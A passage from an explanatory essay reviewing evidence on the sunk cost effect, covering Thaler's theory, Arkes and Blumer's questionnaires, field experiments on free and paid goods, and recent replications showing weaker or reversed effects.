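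One result for the whole Dutch sample does favor Thaler. Students who paid nothing were significantly less likely to attend every session than students who paid something, by 12 percentage points. The amount did not seem to matter, since those who paid €10 attended at least as often as those who paid in full. On Thaler's account, the step from paying nothing to paying something should have the largest effect. In the theater example, the trouble of going out would feel like a loss of 4.14 to someone with a free season ticket, compared with 3.04 at $8 and 2.84 at $15. Arkes and Blumer gave nobody a free ticket, so they did not test the effect of paying something rather than nothing.

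The experiments in Africa provide little support for this reading. Zambian households that paid something were 5.7 percentage points more likely than those that paid nothing to say they were treating their water, and 3.2 points more likely to have chlorine in it, but both estimates have margins of error of about 9 points. In Kenya, women who paid for their nets were about 2 points less likely to be using them than women who got them free, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

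### Cheap goods and useful goods

Ketel and colleagues thought the results most plausibly differed because of the size of the discounts, which were worth less than a dollar in Zambia and Kenya and between €10 and €75 in the Netherlands. But the sums in Zambia were large enough to affect purchases, since nearly 80 percent of households bought Clorin at 300 kwacha and only about half did at 800. If small discounts are too weak to produce a sunk cost effect, it is also hard to believe that a $2 discount produced one in Ohio.

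In Thaler's 1980 account, the effect of a payment depends on its size relative to the trouble of using what it bought. On the 1992 curve, dividing every amount by a hundred would leave the family's decision about the snowstorm unchanged. Their $40 payment was four times the trouble of the storm, valued at $10, and it raised the amount of trouble they would accept by 37 percent. A payment a fifth as large as the trouble would raise that amount by about 8 percent. Treating a household's water for a month is probably more of a nuisance than losing a few cents, so even a real effect could be small.

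Clorin is also a poor test because a household that doesn't put it in drinking water can still use it for something else. In follow-up interviews with 49 women who used Clorin, 61 percent said they also used it for chores such as washing clothes and cleaning toilets. Ashraf and colleagues estimated that the same amount of bleach would cost about 300 kwacha in an ordinary cleaning product, and they had assigned 84 percent of households a final price of 300 kwacha or less. Most buyers who used the bottle on their laundry therefore had little to regret, whereas Thaler's family gets nothing from a ticket if they stay home.

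The nets raise a similar problem. Women who were not using their nets most often said they were waiting for the baby to be born or for an older net to wear out. They had postponed using the nets rather than wasted their money.

Oosterbeek, in *Does paying for education affect attendance?*, suggested nearly the opposite explanation, that health products have few alternative uses while time spent in class has many. The claim about health products is hard to reconcile with people using the bleach for laundry, but the point about time is a good one. The people in Thaler's examples give up something substantial to use what they paid for, and a student who spends two or three hours in a statistics tutorial is more like them than someone who adds bleach to a water container.

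Oosterbeek's other example comes from Ecuador, where the government gave free uniforms to some primary schools a year ahead of schedule. Parents would otherwise have spent about $24. Researchers assigned 145 schools at random to get the uniforms early or to wait, then counted the pupils in the top two grades on three unannounced visits. Attendance averaged 92 percent overall, and was 2.3 percentage points lower in the schools assigned free uniforms than in the schools assigned to wait.

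In a 2010 version of the study, the researchers suggested that parents who had paid for uniforms felt more committed to the school. The published version, *Can provision of free school uniforms harm attendance?* (Hidalgo, Onofa and colleagues, 2013), added another possible explanation. Only 63 percent of the schools that were promised uniforms had received them, so the broken promise could have caused the fall in attendance. Free uniforms can also raise attendance. *School Uniforms, Short-Run Participation, and Long-Run Outcomes* describes a lottery in poor Kenyan communities in which winning a uniform reduced absence by 7 percentage points, and by 15 points among children who had not owned one. For those children, a uniform probably removed an obstacle to attending school, which could easily outweigh any loss of commitment.

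Thaler's hypothesis made no exception for cheap or useful goods, so the results from Zambia count against it as a general rule. They are weaker evidence against a narrower claim about tickets and memberships, which are worthless to a buyer who doesn't use them. The Dutch tutorials are a better test of that claim, because a missed session can't be recovered and attending one takes effort. Over the whole sample, paying the full fee instead of nothing raised the share of sessions attended by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to 11.

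## The wish not to waste, and what later replications found

A student who attends a statistics tutorial because it cost €60 gets no more out of it than a student with a free place. Arkes and Blumer thought people carry on in such cases because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted their money. As long as they continue, or even invest more, they can act as if the spending had been sensible.

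Arkes and Blumer found the same reasoning in Congress. In 1981 Senator Sasser defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a very expensive federal project, by arguing that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested." They acknowledged that he might have had other motives, but noted that this was the argument he chose to make in public.

Arkes and Blumer saw the dislike of waste as compatible with prospect theory. They repeated Thaler's derivation and added the theory's certainty effect, the extra weight people give to outcomes that are certain. Canceling the radar-blank plane makes the loss of the $10 million certain, while finishing it leaves some chance of getting the money back. But they thought the dislike of waste gives a psychological reason why sure losses are so unpleasant, which prospect theory lacks. The two accounts also make different predictions in some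 cases, including two of the 1985 questionnaires.

### Two dinners and two presses

In Experiment 6, you buy a TV dinner on sale for $3 and then invite a friend over. The sale dinners have run out, so you pay the regular price of $5 for a second, identical one. When both are cooked, your friend calls to say he is ill. You can eat only one dinner and must throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 dinner.

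Arkes and Blumer set aside the two students who chose the $3 dinner, because they could not explain that choice. Of the rest, 76 percent had no preference, where standard theory predicts 100 percent. As with the ski trips, a few careless readers could bring the figure below 100 percent. Including the two discarded students makes the result more convincing, because careless answers should fall on both dinners about equally, yet 21 students chose the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 15,000 tries. The price also cannot be a sign of quality here, because the dinners are the same. This is the cleanest of the nine questionnaires but also the mildest, since eating the $5 dinner costs nothing and so is hardly a mistake, and three quarters of the students did not care which one they ate.

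The result is hard to explain with Thaler's 1980 derivation, in which a past payment matters because it makes a further hardship, such as the drive through the storm, hurt less. Here you face no further hardship. You have spent $8 and will eat one dinner whatever you choose, so the derivation implies that you should be indifferent. The explanation in Thaler's Nobel lecture fits better, because it treats a payment as a loss only if the buyer gets nothing for it, which is very close to a dislike of waste. On the 1992 estimates of the value function, throwing away the $5 dinner is worth −9.3 and throwing away the $3 dinner −5.9.

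Newer evidence also counts against the idea that a loss hurts less on top of another loss. It comes from a Registered Report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before the researchers collect any data. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman (2025) asked about 250 Americans to compare losing $9 with losing $9 after having already lost $30. Of these, 86 percent thought the $9 loss would hurt more after the earlier loss, and only 8 percent thought it would hurt less. When the earlier loss was $1,000, 79 percent still thought the $9 loss would hurt more, compared with only 33 percent in the original research by Thaler and Johnson.

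Experiment 7 is unusual because a past payment made people less willing to spend. Students imagined that they owned a printing company and had just spent $200,000 modernizing it. In one version they had bought delivery trucks, and in the other a printing press twice as fast as their old one. A week later a bankrupt competitor offered them a computerized press for $10,000, all their savings. It was 50 percent faster than their current press and cost about half as much to run. Of the students who had bought trucks, 49 of 64 (77 percent) said they would buy the computerized press, compared with 43 of 81 (53 percent) of those who had already bought a press.

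The wish to avoid waste explains this difference better than a taste for risk after losses or a separate mental account for presses. Buying the second press would make a week-old $200,000 machine pointless. If big payments make people reckless, both owners should be equally reckless, because both have spent $200,000. If people keep a separate mental account for presses, the owner who has just bought one should be more willing to spend another $10,000 on presses, but that owner was less willing.

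However, an owner who has just doubled the speed of the presses may not have enough work for an even faster one. Arkes and Blumer also noticed that the owner who had bought trucks would end up with a slower press. They reported that the result held up in another experiment that removed this difference, but gave no figures. The details matter because if the two owners start with presses of different speeds, the offers can match in final speed or in percentage improvement, but not in both. One student who turned the offer down wrote, "I already have a good, new press that costs a lot of money." Already having a good press is a sound reason to refuse, but the student also cited its price, which is a sunk cost.

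The students may also have felt that they had used up their budget for presses. A problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981 shows how this could work. People on their way into a theater discover that they have lost either a $10 bill or the $10 ticket they had already bought. In the original study, 88 percent of those who had lost the bill would still buy a ticket, but only 46 percent of those who had lost the ticket would buy another. The usual explanation is mental accounting. People count the lost ticket toward the cost of the play, which now seems to be $20, but they don't count the lost bill. When Li and Feldman repeated the problem, the figures were 90 and 77 percent, so the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 13.

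In both the press and the ticket problems, people let money that is gone affect a new decision. But the earlier payment makes them less inclined to continue, so neither result is a sunk cost effect in the usual sense. A used-up budget could also explain both results, which makes Experiment 7 weaker evidence for a dislike of waste than the dinner problem is.

### Suffering, liking and regret

Arkes and Blumer also asked whether cognitive dissonance could explain their results. Aronson and Mills had used that theory to explain why women who suffered to join a dull group came to like it more. Arkes and Blumer thought it added little, since people who have put money into a failing project are usually distressed by it, not fond of it. The theory also predicts that people who suffer to get to a football game will enjoy it more, but it does not predict who will set out, unless buying a ticket counts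 as suffering. Under the waste explanation, the buyer sets out because he expects to regret wasting the ticket.

The second objection is stronger than the first, because Arkes and Blumer's own students were more optimistic about the unfinished plane than about the new one. Dissonance theory predicts roughly this effect, that people think more highly of something after paying for it.

### The roofer's tarp

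In 1996, Arkes tested the waste explanation directly by varying how wasteful it would be to stop while keeping the sunk cost the same. Students imagined that their company had spent $40,000 on a waterproof cloth for tents. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a cheaper, lighter and more durable tent. The students could finish the project or abandon it and sell the cloth for $5,000. Some read that this was its scrap value. Others read that the buyer was a roofer, who would sew the pieces into a tarp to keep rain off houses while he replaced their shingles. The money was the same in both versions, but 88 percent of students who read the scrap version would finish the tent, compared with 66 percent of those who read the roofer version.

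Arkes ran two other studies of waste at the same time, each with at most 55 participants. In one, last year's income tax program is now worthless, and a new package costs $50, either because it is on sale or because the company takes $30 off for customers who send in the old program. In the other, Mr. Munn turns down a three-ticket pack for $12 because he wants to see only two movies, and pays $5 for each. Mr. Fry pays the same, but nobody offered him the pack. Participants were asked whether one of the men would be more likely to pay $5 to see a third attractive movie.

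Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated all three studies as a Registered Report with 659 Americans, doubling the prices to allow for inflation.

| Scenario | Answer counted | 1996, percent | 2025, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, cloth goes for scrap | Finish the project | 88 | 70 |
| Tent, roofer uses the cloth | Finish the project | 66 | 60 |
| Tax program, no rebate | Buy the new package | 12 | 61 |
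| Tax program, rebate for the old one | Buy the new package | 38 | 65 |
| Movies | Mr. Munn is less likely to go | 71 | 37 |

They counted the tent and movie studies as successful replications, with weaker effects than in 1996, and the tax study as a failure. The failure is weak evidence about waste, because the rebate did not make the purchase seem significantly less wasteful to the participants. The movie result is less of a success than it looks, because more than half of the participants thought the two men equally likely to go. When they rated four possible reasons for their answers, they gave the most weight to consistency with past behavior and the least to avoiding waste. Perhaps they thought that a man who had decided on two movies would stick to two.

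In the remaining scenario, the tent, the two versions differed by 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 17). Participants answered the three scenarios in random order, and among the 225 who saw the tent first, the difference was not significant. Reading the other scenarios first may have made the rest think about waste. But in a group of 225, a real 10-point gap would fail to reach significance more often than not, and Zhu and Feldman warned against making much of this result.

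The roofer did not make abandoning the project seem much less wasteful, either. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the wastefulness of abandoning it at 4.1 with the roofer and 4.3 without him. A 10-point change in decisions is quite large for such a small change in perceived waste. But 60 percent would still finish an inferior tent when somebody had a use for the cloth. Some of them may have thought a tarp was a poor return on years of research, but others were probably not thinking about waste at all.

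### Other people's money

Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found in eight experiments with 6,076 participants that people did not ignore money somebody else had spent. They should be able to ignore it if they persist because they hate to admit their own mistakes.

The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes several of the experiments. In one, you are at a potluck dinner with a slice of cheesecake so rich that you are full after a couple of bites. Either you or a friend bought the cake, for $15 at a local bakery or for $60 at one 45 minutes away. People were more likely to finish the slice if the cake had cost more, even when the friend had paid. In a later version, the buyer could also be an acquaintance from work or a stranger, and the closeness of the relationship made no obvious difference.

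Another of Olivola's experiments corrected the main fault of the 1985 ski trip experiment, which had no condition where both trips cost the same. Participants had plane tickets to Cancun and Montreal for the same weekend. The Cancun ticket had cost more than the Montreal ticket, the same, or less, though the seats were equally good. Participants chose a trip, then said which they would take if there were no sunk costs. They were more likely to choose the trip they liked less when it had cost more than the other than when it had cost the same or less. The same happened when friends had bought the tickets.

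These results are hard to explain by self-justification, since a guest who leaves a stranger's cheesecake has no bad decision to defend. They fit better with a general dislike of waste, because an uneaten $60 cake is wasted whoever paid for it. They also complicate Thaler's snowstorm example, in which he assumed that a family with free tickets would have no sunk cost. If a friend bought the tickets, the family may go partly because of what the friend paid, and comparing bought tickets with gifts could then understate the sunk cost effect.

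Other researchers have since found a sunk cost effect even when nothing goes to waste. In a 2025 preprint, De Mattei and Michael reported four experiments with 1,481 participants, including situations where people could use the earlier investment for a new goal. Another person's effort still made participants more likely to persist, and in one experiment it had a larger effect than their own. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants carried out a task instead of reading a story. They persisted more after they or a partner had put effort into it, even though stopping would have wasted nothing.

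So people do not need to fear waste to show the effect, although the tent study suggests that waste can strengthen it. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, argues that people persist mostly to protect their reputations and relationships. This would explain why a partner's effort matters, but it fits less well with Olivola's finding that the effect was no stronger when others could see the choice, or when the person who had paid was a friend rather than a stranger. In the task experiments, participants persisted more when they thought their partner could see their decisions, but the experimenters reported this as a separate influence. Being watched might make people persist with many things, whether or not anyone has invested in them.

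### Repeating the questionnaires

By far the largest replication was *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as Many Labs, which used a scenario based on Thaler's snowstorm. More than 6,300 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States, imagined having a ticket to see their favorite football team play an important game on a freezing day. Some were to imagine they had paid for the ticket, and others that they had got it free. They then rated how likely they were to go on a scale from 1 to 9.

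People who had paid were more likely to go, by 0.27 standard deviations (99 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.34). The earlier study that Klein and colleagues were repeating had found a difference of 0.23. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who paid would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with a free ticket about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The result was significant in half of the samples and never significant in the opposite direction. Most samples had fewer than 200 people, too few to detect such a small effect reliably. The effect varied between samples no more than expected by chance, and it was about as strong online as in the laboratory.

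This is good evidence that the answers to Thaler's question are real and stable. It also shows that the early researchers needed a lot of luck to detect an effect. An experiment needs about 430 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, and Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment had 54.

Even with a very large sample, we cannot tell what the participants thought the payment meant. Someone who buys a ticket to an important game is probably a keener fan than someone who is given one, so participants may have imagined themselves as keener when they had paid. Thaler worried about this selection effect in market data, and random assignment does not remove it from a story if readers fill in the details for themselves.

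Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, used a scenario closer to the original ski trips. They repeated three studies that Dilip Soman published in 2001. Their 821 American participants imagined that they had tickets to a play and a rock concert and would rather go to the concert, but had invested more in the play. Forty-eight percent chose the play when they had invested money, and 13 percent did when they had invested time. Soman had found 62 percent for money and 5 percent for time. Since the preference for the concert was the same in both versions, careless reading cannot easily explain the difference. But a higher price may suggest a better play more strongly than hours spent getting a ticket do.

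Their second study is a better version of the plane question. Participants imagined entering a competition for inventors, in which they could complete either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump at the same remaining cost. Last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine, which made the pump look like the better choice. Some participants were told they had already invested in the engine, and others that they had invested in neither. The equal remaining cost removes the worst problem with the 1985 plane question, in which the last million dollars bought much more for one company than for the other.

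The effect survived, with 31 percent of participants who had already spent money on the engine choosing to continue with it, compared with 11 percent of those who had not. When the investment was time, the figures were 35 and 7 percent. Soman had found an effect for money but none for time, and had argued that people do not keep accounts of their time as they do of their money. Petrov and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of time and money in this study, even though the same participants had treated the two very differently in the concert question. Arkes and Blumer included time in their definition of the effect. The engine results support that definition, but nobody has a good explanation of why the concert results do not.

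The 1985 questions themselves have had less attention. By 2018 researchers in Hong Kong had run a direct replication of Experiments 1 and 4 (the ski trips and the estimates of the plane's chances), but they do not seem to have published the result.

A larger doubt about all these questionnaires is whether people do what they say they would. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual effect with hypothetical scenarios. They then had participants invest real money and decide whether to put in more. This produced the opposite effect, with people less likely to continue the larger their first investment was. Negrini and colleagues suggested that people who dislike risk or losses, and who consider each decision by itself, would behave this way. Evidently, a hypothetical scenario can produce the same effect in repeated studies even though the effect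 reverses when people have money at stake.
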